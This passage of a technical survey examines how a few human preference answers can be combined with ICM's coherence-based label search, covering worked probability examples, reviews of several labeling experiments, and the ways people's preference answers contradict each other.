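The model may not follow the examples in its prompt, and a prompt doesn't enforce logical rules. Mahbub and colleagues asked models separately about two survey answers that exclude each other, and counted how often a model accepted both or rejected both. This happened less often with examples labeled by ICM than with gold-labeled examples, but the prompt couldn't rule it out. ICM's prompt also presents the person's answers and the search's guesses in the same form, so 20 answers can have little influence among a hundred guesses.

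A small set of correct examples may not help much by itself. On the survey of 13 countries, Mahbub and colleagues found that prompts with 20 or 30 ICM labels worked at least as well as prompts with the same number of gold labels. For majority views, 20 answers are probably more useful for correcting the search than for replacing it.

### Answers as training data

The answers can also change the model itself. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

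−Σ log P_θ(a_i | x_i)

over the answered cases, and the search then uses the new model to score labelings. The answers affect every later prediction without taking up space in the prompt, which makes this method attractive for thousands of labels.

A model with billions of parameters can memorise twenty answers without learning what they have in common. Qiu and colleagues point out more generally that a model as flexible as a language model overfits when it fits a few labels exactly, and they use coherence to counteract this. Training is also hard to reverse. If the person withdraws an answer, one has to retrain from an earlier copy of the model.

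In principle, the search could score a labeling by training a model on it. Qiu and colleagues define a version of coherence as minus the total loss when a model trains on the labeled cases one after another. But they consider this measure almost certainly intractable to optimise by gradient descent, the standard method for training models. Training a few weights on top of a fixed model is more realistic with a small budget.

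### A full run with four replies

Suppose the person has said A over B and C over D. If the search treats both answers as hard constraints, six of the 24 rankings remain. For the other four pairs, a model gives a probability of 0.55 to each of A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. The relative weight of each remaining ranking is the product of four probabilities, 0.55 for each of these pairs it orders as the model favors and 0.45 for each it reverses.

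| Order | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.0915 | 24% |
| A, C, B, D | 0.0749 | 20% |
| A, C, D, B | 0.0613 | 16% |
| C, A, B, D | 0.0613 | 16% |
| C, A, D, B | 0.0501 | 13% |
| C, D, A, B | 0.0410 | 11% |

Dividing each weight by the total, 0.380, gives the probabilities. A search for the highest score returns A, B, C, D.

Adding up the probabilities of the orders that contain each label gives 89% for A over D, 60% each for A over C and B over D, and only 24% for B over C. The model initially gave all four labels 55%. They now differ because the person's two answers, A over B and C over D, leave six possible orders, and B beats C in only one of them while A beats D in five.

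The next question should be about A and C or about B and D, since those labels are closest to even. Either would provide 0.97 bits. Suppose the question is about A and C, and the person picks C. Because A beats B, C must also beat B. Three orders remain: C > A > B > D (40%), C > A > D > B (33%) and C > D > A > B (27%). The probability of B over D is now 40% and that of A over D is 73%, so the next question is about B and D, the pair closer to even.

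If the person says B over D, the only possible order left is C, A, B, D, and four answers have fixed all six labels. If they say D over B, one more question about A and D settles the order. If the person had said A over C, the remaining questions would have followed the same pattern with the same probabilities. The average is 4.6 answers, compared with six for asking about every pair.

With soft evidence and an error rate of 10%, the same answers have less effect. After the first two, the probability of B over C is 31% instead of 24%. After the person says C over A, the probability of C over B is 86% instead of 100%. More answers can bring a label closer to certainty but never make it completely certain.

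### The best labeling or the most probable labels?

After the first two answers, the most probable order is A, B, C, D, which puts B over C. That label is probably wrong, because the other five orders all put C over B and have a combined probability of 76%.

The order A, C, B, D is the better choice for getting the most labels right. It contains the more probable label for every pair, and on average 4.85 of its six labels are correct, compared with 4.33 for A, B, C, D. In the earlier sauce example, the most probable combination also differed from the most probable single choices.

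Picking the more probable label for each pair can produce inconsistent labels. Suppose the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely. Then A over B, B over C and C over A each have a probability of 2/3, but together they form a cycle. The integer program for finding the closest ranking avoids such cycles. With the label probabilities as its weights, it returns the ranking with the highest expected number of correct labels.

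For larger sets, a Gibbs sampler can estimate the probabilities. It keeps the answered labels fixed, redraws the others, and records how often each label is "yes". This works only at β = 1, which reproduces the model's own probabilities. In the example with four replies, B over C would appear in 24% of samples at β = 1 and in 85% at β = 10. A sampler tuned to find the best labeling would therefore make a doubtful label look fairly certain.

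Repeated ICM runs are a rougher substitute. The share of runs that return a labeling isn't its probability, because it depends partly on how easily the search reaches that labeling, but a label that changes from run to run still deserves a warning.

The search should therefore report either several good labelings or a probability for each label, depending on the use. A reward model can train directly on probabilities, and a person checking the result can use them to see which labels are doubtful. For examples in a prompt, a complete labeling is probably better, since Mahbub and colleagues found that coherent sets of labels worked better than equally accurate but less coherent ones.

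### Earlier designs

Xiaojin Zhu, John Lafferty and Zoubin Ghahramani combined questions with automatic labeling in 2003. Their method links similar cases in a network, and the more similar two cases are, the stronger their link. Answered cases keep a value of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and every other case takes the average of its neighbors' values, weighted by link strength. Three unanswered cases in a row between a "yes" and a "no" get the values 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the person then says "yes" to the middle one, the other two rise to 1 and 0.5.

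Solving a set of linear equations gives these values exactly, so the method needs no restarts. It produces a graded value for every case instead of a single best labeling. The next question is about the case whose answer is expected to leave the fewest errors overall. This favors a case that represents a large cluster over an isolated one that is more uncertain.

Links between similar cases can only make their labels more alike. This is a weakness for preference labels because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are almost the same text but need opposite labels.

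A logic solver can handle such rules. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, paired one with questions in a system called CLEO. It searches for the object a person likes best, such as a plot for a house. The solver extends the MaxSAT approach to conditions on numbers, such as a price below 300,000 euros. Each round has three steps:

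1. Fit a weight to each possible wish, such as "has a garden" or "close to my parents and to the kindergarten".
2. Have the solver find the best object under those weights, and a second one that differs from it.
3. Ask the person which of the two they prefer, and add the answer to the data.

CLEO treats known rules, such as the budget, as hard constraints and the person's answers as soft evidence. It fits the weights w by minimising

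‖w‖₁ + C Σ ξ²,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This part favors explanations that use only a few wishes. The person's chosen object should beat the other by at least one point, and ξ is the amount by which it falls short. The price of overruling an answer thus grows with how strongly the weights oppose it, whereas the Bayesian score charges a fixed amount. CLEO sets C by checking how well the fitted weights predict answers left out of the fit, so it needs no error rate.

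In simulations of the house search, CLEO typically needed 22 comparisons to find the best plot when the buyer had three wishes and 69 when they had nine. The simulated buyers chose wrongly about 13% of the time when two plots differed by five points, and almost never when they differed by 20. A single wish could be worth up to 100 points, so their mistakes were mostly on close calls. Even so, some runs stopped improving no matter how many questions CLEO asked. Campigotto and colleagues attribute this to questions that weren't informative enough to correct a poor start. Soft evidence lets a system recover from a mistake only if its later questions are informative enough.

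Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, use a simpler update in a recent system of this kind. They learn which explanations of a Sudoku move people find easiest to follow. Each feature of an explanation has a weight, and a lower total is better. After each answer, the weights change by

η × (features of the rejected explanation − features of the chosen one),

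where η sets the size of the step. One of their examples compares an explanation that uses eight known cells and one rule with another that uses four cells and three rules. If both weights start at 1, the totals are 9 and 7, so the system prefers the second. Suppose the person prefers the first. With η = 0.05, the totals become 7.5 and 6.5, and the system still disagrees with the answer it has just received. With η = 0.15, they become 4.5 and 5.5, and it agrees. A small step protects against slips but needs more answers, which is a high price when the budget is 20.

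### Treating answers as noise-free

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) instead treated every answer as correct in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. Their system, UserAlign, asks a user for comparisons to find the reply they like best among 20, or the image they like best among 40. Like Zhao and Jun, they represent the user by a vector θ and model the user's answers with the logistic formula.

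A cautious version of UserAlign keeps every θ that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one. The main version also discards every θ that disagrees with any single answer. Each answer therefore rules out everything on one side of a plane through the center of the space of possible preferences. Pădurean and colleagues argue that relying on every answer in this way is realistic for short sessions on one task, where people typically have clear and stable preferences.

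In most of their tests, a language model played the user. The table shows how often it preferred the selected reply or image to the generating model's default. The last column is for a method that asks about random pairs, then picks the best option under the best-fitting θ.

| Task | UserAlign | Cautious version, up to 199 questions | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 98.7% after 19 questions | 84.7% | 90.0% after 20 |
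| Travel | 100% after 21 | 76.7% | 85.3% after 20 |
| Images | 94.7% after 49 | 59.3% | 84.0% after 50 |
| Questions from specialist fields | 96.3% after 21 | 72.5% | 81.6% after 20 |

This result favors hard constraints less clearly than it seems to, because the cautious version was a weak baseline. By its formula, the tolerance with 64 features is so wide that 199 answers can't rule out any θ. The method with random pairs also treats answers as soft evidence, and it did much better. So the cautious version seems to have done badly because of how it chose its questions, not because it treated answers as soft evidence.

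The simulated users also suited the noise-free assumption, since their settings made them give nearly the same answer every time. When UserAlign ran until no doubt remained, it took about as many questions as a simple knockout, where the winner of each comparison faces the next reply and finding the best of 20 takes 19 comparisons. With 64 features and only 20 replies, some θ fits almost any ranking, so the cuts rule out little that transitivity doesn't already. UserAlign saved questions by stopping sooner. With a looser stopping rule, it reached 100% on the food questions after about 11 comparisons.

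A study with 960 people gives better evidence about real answers. When participants followed their own tastes in food, they preferred UserAlign's choice to the default 85.8% of the time after ten questions, compared with 76.7% for random pairs. For images, the figures after 20 questions were 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. So human mistakes didn't ruin the method, but the goal tolerated some of them, because eliminating the best reply can still leave another that beats the default. There is less room for error when every pair needs a correct label.

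UserAlign also handles contradictions poorly. If no θ fits all the answers, it uses only the θ that fits best. No other reply can then look better than the one it already favors, so its stopping rule ends the session at the first contradiction it detects, when another question would be most useful.

For a short session with clear choices, hard constraints are still a reasonable way to decide what to ask. Running the final search again with the same answers as soft evidence is a simple safeguard. If a label changes, the first result depended on treating every answer as correct, and that label is a good candidate for any remaining question.

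## What experiments show about combining questions and search

Few experiments combine selected questions with a search over the remaining labels. Mahbub and colleagues ran the one that comes closest to the full loop. In one of their results, for Nigeria, test accuracy was 70% when they asked about ICM's least confident labels and 42% when they asked about random ones. Other experiments mix a limited number of outside labels with a model's own, but don't search over whole labelings.

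### One round of questions for three countries

Mahbub and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA in their experiment, where each case is a claim about what most people in a country would answer. They kept 180 questions with two or three possible answers and complete results for 13 countries. They split each country's claims into four parts and tested each part using labels from the other three as examples.

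1. Run ICM to label a country's claims, with Llama 3.1 70B as the base model.
2. Find the label to which the model gives the lowest probability, given all the other labels.
3. Look up the survey's answer for that claim.
4. Fix that label as a hard constraint and run ICM again.
5. Put the new labels into a chat model's prompt and test the model on the claims held back.

They obtained one answer per part, so four per country. The examples for each test came from the other parts, so each prediction should have drawn on at most three of the four answers.

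They compared this rule with random selection and with a rule they call active learning, which picks the claim on which the chat model has the lowest confidence when given examples in its prompt. Active learning and ICM confidence are both forms of uncertainty sampling and differ mainly in which model's confidence they use.

| Country | Selection rule | Test accuracy | Label accuracy | Coherence score |
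|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | ICM confidence | 70% | 92% | 142.0 |
| Nigeria | Active learning | 37% | 61% | 107.9 |
| Nigeria | Random | 42% | 79% | 99.2 |
| Britain | ICM confidence | 76% | 90% | 125.1 |
| Britain | Active learning | 72% | 83% | 111.5 |
| Britain | Random | 61% | 77% | 101.9 |
| Indonesia | ICM confidence | 61% | 75% | 150.0 |
| Indonesia | Active learning | 54% | 72% | 148.6 |
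| Indonesia | Random | 54% | 81% | 138.2 |

Label accuracy is the share of ICM's own labels that match the survey. A higher coherence score is better, but the score is positive, so it can't be the log probability that "coherence" refers to elsewhere in this field.

Selection by ICM confidence had the highest test accuracy in all three countries. Mahbub and colleagues write that it also had the best label accuracy, but random selection did better on that measure for Indonesia (81% compared with 75%). This matters to anyone who wants the labels themselves and not just examples for a prompt.

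In all three countries, the answers lowered coherence while test accuracy rose, so a user who judged the labelings by coherence alone would have rejected the new, more accurate ones.

It is unclear how much the result for Nigeria improved. Mahbub and colleagues describe a jump of more than thirty points from a "roughly even baseline", but elsewhere give the gain as 33%. If the result rose 33 points to 70%, it started at 37%, which is worse than chance. If it rose by 33% in relative terms, it started at about 53% and gained 17 points. In that case, the result for Nigeria was worse with the answers that the other two rules obtained than with no answers.

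### Better questions or luckier searches?

Correct answers seem to have made the remaining labels much worse in several runs, which shouldn't happen. Before any answers, ICM's labels were 77% accurate for Nigeria, 84% for Britain and 82% for Indonesia. In four of the nine runs with answers, accuracy was at least six percentage points below the country's starting figure. The largest fall was for Nigeria with active learning, from 77% to 61%.

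The most likely explanation is that some of the searches settled on poor labelings. All the runs with answers used the same seed, whereas Mahbub and colleagues kept the best of several random starts in their main experiments. The confidence rule's labelings also had the highest coherence scores in every country, as one would expect if its searches had gone better. Ten restarts for each rule would have shown how much of the 28-point gap for Nigeria came from the questions.

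The samples were also small. The published label accuracies seem to come from about 100 claims per country (Britain's 83.50%, for example, fits 86 out of 103). If the test scores come from similar numbers of claims, the four-point lead over active learning in Britain amounts to about four claims. The lead in Nigeria is far too large to be sampling error, but the search could still have found a good result by luck.

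The choice of countries probably exaggerates the benefit too. The main text says these three were the countries where ICM had the lowest test accuracy, but an appendix says they were the ones where the selection rules differed by a statistically significant amount. Choosing low scorers favors countries whose first search was unlucky, so their scores would tend to rise in a second search even without new answers. Choosing by significance favors countries where chance enlarged the differences. Mahbub and colleagues found no significant change in the other ten countries, so it is fairer to say that the answers helped detectably in three of 13 countries.

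Mahbub and colleagues used a simulated respondent and ran the loop only once, although it is designed to repeat. They also didn't test the answers as prompt examples without a second search, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the answers from that of searching again. The 2026 thesis *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* mentions a separate small test in which human corrections seemed to support limited changes to ICM's labels, but its abstract gives no figures.

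### Adding the model's own labels

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, tested a different combination over four rounds. Their system, CoAct, trains a language model to solve math and physics problems using preference labels. Some of the labels come from an outside judge and the rest from the model itself. Each round works like this:

1. The model answers each problem eight times.
2. The most common answer becomes the preferred one and the least common becomes the rejected one.
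3. The judge checks 300 of these labels and reverses any that are wrong. Half are the labels with the least agreement among the eight answers. The other half have high agreement but come from problems unlike those the judge has already confirmed.
4. The model writes new problems similar to ones it has solved correctly, and labels them in the same way.
5. The model trains on the checked labels and on its own high-agreement labels.

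Uncertainty sampling misses confident mistakes, a weakness that the second half of step 3 addresses. CoAct picks high-agreement labels by measuring how far each problem is from the confirmed ones in the model's internal representation. In the last round, 83% to 87% of the labels it picked this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when picking the labels with the lowest agreement from the same group.

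The judge was GPT-5 with the correct answers in front of it, so no person took part. These are the accuracies of Llama3-8B after four rounds, or 1,200 checked labels:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Random checked labels | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Checked labels from the best competing rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct's checked labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
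| CoAct's checked labels and new problems | 39.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| CoAct's checked labels and the model's own | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| All of CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

With only its checked labels, CoAct did worse than the best competing selection rule on all three tasks, and no better than random selection on MATH. Its lead therefore came from the unchecked labels and the new problems. The competing rules were tested without either, so the experiment doesn't show whether random selection would have worked as well with the same additions.

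CoAct's lead over the strongest competitor was also smaller than Xu, Parmar and colleagues state. Their results show leads of 0.3 to 4.8 points across both models and all three tasks, rather than four to eight. With the stronger model, Qwen3-4B, every rule ended between 93.6% and 94.8% on GSM8K, which left little room for question selection to matter. The model's own labels can also hurt performance at first. Llama3-8B could solve hardly any MATH problems before training, and after one round CoAct had reached only 8.5%, compared with at least 11% for every other rule.

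Xu, Parmar and colleagues offer a formula for how much unchecked labels are worth. With N_o checked labels and N_m unchecked ones, of which a share ε are wrong, the effective number of labels is

N_o + N_m(1 − 2ε)².

In the last round on GSM8K, Llama3-8B trained on 300 checked and 734 unchecked labels, and GPT-5 agreed with about 81% of the model's labels. If the remaining 19% is taken as the error rate ε, each unchecked label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a checked one, and all 734 are worth about 280. The paper presents this formula as a guarantee of improvement, but its proof only shows that a noisy label carries *at most* that fraction of a clean label's information, so the formula gives an upper limit.

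The formula also assumes that errors are random. With 20 answers from a person and 1,980 machine labels that are 80% accurate, it gives an effective total of 733 labels. But if the wrong 20% are the cases where this person differs from most people, adding more machine labels makes the result less accurate for them.

### Giving the answers enough weight

A few human answers can easily have little effect when mixed with thousands of machine labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. GPT-4o first labels every pair of replies, and a reward model trains on those labels. Where the reward model's prediction differs from a label it was trained on, the label is probably wrong or the case difficult. The method automatically reverses the labels with the largest differences and sends those with the next-largest differences to human annotators.

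Two further steps prepare the data for the next round. The method discards many of the doubtful machine labels, and it repeats each human label, typically four times. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons between chatbot replies, the results were:

- 87.7% accuracy with the full method
- 75.7% with no human labels
- 75.8% with human labels but without the discarding and repetition

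The human labels made almost no difference until the method gave them extra weight and removed some of the machine labels that outnumbered them. The same happened with a set of summaries, where the three figures were 83.7%, 75.2% and 76.0%. This supports a search that treats the person's answers as hard constraints or assigns them a realistic error rate, instead of treating them like any other label.

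Randomly selecting the same number of human labels gave only marginal gains. This doesn't clearly show that targeting the questions helps, because the random baseline seems to have simply added the human labels to GPT-4o's, and adding targeted labels in the same way also gave almost no gain. A better comparison would have given the random labels the same extra weight as the targeted ones.

When the annotators were asked in several rounds, accuracy by the fourth round was up to 4.2% higher than when they labeled everything at once, but splitting the budget into still smaller batches brought no clear benefit. The respondents were again simulated, this time with stored labels. A model had flipped 20–25% of these labels before they were used as gold labels, which probably made them easier for another model to predict.

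### Spreading 500 labels with a classifier

Another way to extend a few labels is to use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. Alessio Galatolo and Meriem Beloucif took this approach in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* and found that activations for preferred and rejected replies differ on average, even in base models.

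The method trains a linear classifier on the activations for 500 labeled pairs. The classifier then scores both replies in each of up to 50,000 unlabeled pairs and labels the higher-scoring reply as preferred. It labels each pair separately, without using search or logical rules or selecting which questions to ask.

The classifier's labels matched the stored labels on 58% to 62% of pairs in HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. With base models, they matched on 75% to 79% of pairs in another data set, Nectar. Asking the models directly which reply was better gave chance-level results on HH-RLHF at every model size, but the largest model reached 90% on Nectar. The classifier is therefore most useful when asking the model directly doesn't produce accurate labels.

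Galatolo and Beloucif then trained five models on the classifier's labels for HH-RLHF, using direct preference optimization. A language model compared their replies with those of models trained directly on the original 500 labels. Replies from training on the classifier's labels won more often for four of the five models. The margin was 18 points for the largest model, but only 0.4 points for another.

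Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models on all 50,000 pairs with random labels. The models trained on the classifier's labels beat these by only three to seven points in four cases and did worse in the fifth. Some of the advantage over training on 500 labels may therefore come from training on many more replies, whatever their labels.

Results were more impressive with IPO, a training method meant to be less sensitive to wrong labels. In a small human evaluation, annotators preferred an IPO model trained on the classifier's labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels, by 76% to 19%. But on Nectar and a third data set, UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the classifier's labels in all ten comparisons, so a good IPO result is weak evidence that the labels match anyone's preferences.

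Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa to build a classifier, which then labeled about 27,000 pairs from people around the world. In six of eight tests, models trained on the classifier's labels gave replies more like those the group preferred than models trained on all the labels available from the group (the count is seven in the paper's text but six in its table). Similarity to preferred replies is only a rough measure of preference, and nobody from the group judged the new replies.

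The method also needs more answers than one person is likely to give. In a test with 10 to 1,000 labels, performance began to improve only after about 100 labels.

### The experiments side by side

The studies measured different things, so the gains in the last column aren't comparable with one another.

| Study | Who answered | Number of answers | What was searched | What was gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
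| Mahbub and colleagues | Survey results | 4 per country | Whole labelings, using ICM | 7 to 28 points of test accuracy over random questions in three countries |
| Xu, Parmar and colleagues (CoAct) | GPT-5 with the correct answers | 1,200 over four rounds | Nothing; the model voted on each problem | 0.3 to 4.8 points over the best competing rule |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (RLTHF) | Stored labels, some flipped by a model | 6% of the data set | Nothing; a reward model checked each label | HH-RLHF accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% |
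| Galatolo and Beloucif | Stored labels | 500 | Nothing; a classifier labeled each pair | As useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original labels |

Only Mahbub and colleagues searched for a labeling that was consistent as a whole, and they used by far the fewest answers. The studies with more answers give better evidence that outside labels and machine labels can work together. But they don't show that searching for consistency helps, and 500 or 1,200 answers is far more than most people would give.

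### Experiments with real people

Simulated respondents may also make question selection look better than it is. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods that learn a goal from comparisons between two recorded attempts at a task, such as moving through a maze. The main experiments used simulated answers that always favored the attempt with the higher score. With real answers from crowdworkers, active selection did no better than random selection for any of the methods. The paper suggests that this happened because the workers wanted different things, which would be less of a problem with a single person. Oh and colleagues found that random selection was hard to beat even with simulated judges.

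The closest experiment with live participants is in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). A language model first identified ten qualities that might matter in moral dilemmas and ten that might matter in movies, such as privacy or emotional depth. Then 450 people each made 20 choices about dilemmas, and 449 others each made 20 choices between movies. Learning each person's preferences in terms of these qualities, rather than ten random combinations of features, improved accuracy on choices left out of the fit by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for movies.

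Some participants also saw what the system had inferred from each choice and could correct it. For dilemmas, confirming or removing the inferences added 4.5 points of accuracy, and adjusting them on a five-level scale added 2.3 points. For movies, the scale added 2.6 points, but confirming or removing inferences made no significant difference. Participants still preferred the summaries of their tastes that included those corrections, so a person's approval of a description of their values is not enough to show that it predicts their choices better.

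Corrections helped most after a few choices, when the system had the least information about the person. This suggests that a short session should include questions about reasons as well as verdicts. But Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't search for a consistent labeling or choose their questions adaptively, and they leave adaptive questioning to future work.

### The missing trial

The most important missing experiment would follow live participants through several rounds of questions and searches. Half could get selected questions and half random ones. The researchers could use each person's answers to produce two labelings, one with the search and one without it. This would separate the benefit of selecting questions from the benefit of searching, which none of the experiments above does. Every search would need several restarts, and every participant would need to answer some random questions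 whose answers are withheld from the search.

Such a trial needn't be very large. Given the variation between people, a trial that compares conditions within each participant would need about 40 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.5 points, which is what Wojtowicz and colleagues found. Detecting a gain of 2.3 points would take a little over 200. The test of question selection would need more participants because it compares different groups of people. Asking each person some questions twice would also help, because survey results and stored labels can't show how well a search works when someone changes their answer.

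## When the person's answers contradict each other

If someone's answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a search that enforces transitivity and treats the answers as hard constraints cannot return a labeling. If it treats them as soft evidence, it can return one, but the labeling must contradict at least one answer, and the model may determine which. People also contradict themselves by answering the same question differently on different days. The best response depends on why the answers conflict.

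### Four causes

The person may have made a slip, such as misreading a reply or clicking on the wrong one. They may be indifferent between the replies and have picked one only because the question required it. Their preference may depend on context, such as the wording of the question or the order of the replies. Or they may have changed their mind.

Repeating a question helps to tell these apart. Suppose the person compares A and B six times on different days:

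- A, A, B, A, A, A suggests a slip.
- A, B, B, A, B, A suggests indifference.
- A, A, A, B, B, B suggests a change of mind.
- Always choosing the reply on the left suggests that context matters.

These patterns are only clues, because someone who picks at random will switch exactly once in six answers 16% of the time, which can look like a change of mind. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) also proves a theoretical limit for people who say yes or no to cases such as medical scans. If a person becomes more likely to say "yes" as the probability of disease rises, their answers fit someone who applies a sharp threshold every time but whose threshold varies. The frequency of each answer therefore can't show whether the person is careless or unsettled.

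Rewording a question gives more information than only repeating it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) suggests that someone who rates the same content differently at different times may have no real view of it. If the rating changes with the wording, the person may be forming a preference on the spot from whatever the wording emphasizes. Neither repeating nor rewording the question will reveal that someone always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because their answers will be consistent.

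Giving the person more time can help show whether contradictory answers come from the context of the question or from indifference between the options. Adding a clearly inferior option often draws people toward the option it most resembles. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) found that this effect fades as people revise their quick first choices, unless the two main options are equally good.

### How often people contradict themselves

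Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients' positions and the order of the features changed. In the larger of the paper's two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, each of these pairs appeared twice per session.

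At least 99% of answers matched the person's own usual choice on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% did on three pairs that divided people. Forty-seven of the 52 people contradicted themselves at least once across the six pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this. On the divisive pairs, people took a median of eight seconds to give their unusual answers and six to give their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. People contradicted themselves more when the two patients were nearly equal under these weights, which suggests that the contradictions came from close calls.

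Some participants may also have changed how they decided. Models fitted to two sessions with the same person predicted the same choice for 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule. But random slips would also lower agreement, and the simulated person made none.

Chatbot replies may produce more contradictions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared replies to their own past questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is compatible with random choice. Some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other reply, so outright reversals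 may be less common than these figures suggest.

Other judgments seem steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the first. But agreeing within one point is easier than giving the same yes-or-no answer twice.

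Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing data sets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies from 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is, and 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning. These percentages can't be read directly as label error rates, because a change from 80 to 95 would usually leave a yes-or-no label the same.

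Contradictory answers may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come partly from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Estimating the error rate

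Repeated answers can supply q, the error rate that soft evidence requires. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, two answers to the same question differ with probability

2q(1 − q).

The 32% disagreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore implies an error rate of 20%. For the "much better" answers alone, it implies about 15%.

One person's repeated answers give a much rougher estimate of q. If one of five changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 50%. A single value also fits badly, because in the kidney study less than 1% of answers were unusual on clear cases and about 13% on divisive ones. The logistic model handles this better because it makes mistakes less likely as the gap between two replies grows. If the search needs a single q, one can run it with q at 10% and again at 20%, and treat any labels that change as doubtful.

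### Are preferences ever truly intransitive?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported apparent cycles in 1969. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Eight students, chosen because a preliminary test suggested that their preferences might be intransitive, compared each pair 20 times. Several usually took the bigger prize when the odds were nearly equal but took the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles, so their choices formed a cycle.

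Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this interpretation in 2011, after re-examining Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that a person whose ranking varies can produce a cycle on average, even if they have a proper ranking at every moment. The three equally likely orders in the earlier example, ABC, BCA and CAB, produce such a cycle.

There is a limit to what such variation can produce. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements A over B, B over C and C over A, so a mixture of rankings must satisfy

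P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

If the person gives each of the three answers in the cycle 60% of the time, the rates sum to 1.8, and a ranking that varies between questions can explain the cycle. At 80% the rates sum to 2.4, which is too high for varying rankings to produce. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

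A person's answers may contain a cycle because the person moves between several rankings. If so, it is reasonable to require a transitive labeling, but that labeling may describe only one of those rankings.

### Errors that a consistency check misses

Suppose the person's true order is A, B, C, and each of their three answers is wrong independently with probability 0.1. The chance of at least one error is

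1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

Only two combinations of errors produce a cycle. Either the answer about A and C is the only wrong one, or it is the only right one. The chance of a cycle is therefore

0.9² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.09.

An error occurs in 27% of triples but only 9% show a cycle, so a consistency check misses two-thirds of the faulty triples. In the ones it misses, the answers form a valid but incorrect ranking. For example, if the true order is A, B, C and the person mistakenly says B over A, their answers fit the order B, A, C. A triple that passes the check still has a 20% chance of containing an error.

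The check misses even more errors if people make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Suppose the error rate is 15% for each pair of neighbors and 2% for A and C. Then 29% of triples contain an error but fewer than 4% contain a cycle, so the check catches only one faulty triple in eight.

Errors on close pairs matter less to the person, but they may still damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the models' ability to tell good replies from bad ones, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. The test exaggerates the danger, because real people get only some close pairs wrong.

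### Remedies and their cost

| Remedy | Extra questions | Most useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question | 1 to 3 per cycle | Slips | The person remembers the first answer |
| Ask linking questions | 2 per disputed pair | Slips on memorable pairs | The answers may not bear on the disputed pair |
| Lower the answer's weight | None | Slips and close calls | The model overrules an unusual taste |
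| Permit "no preference" | None | Indifference | The person avoids hard trade-offs |
| Show the conflict | About 1 per conflict | Slips and changes of mind | The person feels pressure to agree |

The simplest remedy is to repeat a question. Suppose a person compares three items in pairs and the answers form a cycle. Each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. Three of the rankings contradict only one answer, and each of these has a 30% chance of being the true one. Asking one of the questions again raises the chance of picking the true ranking to 54%, and asking all three again raises it to 76%.

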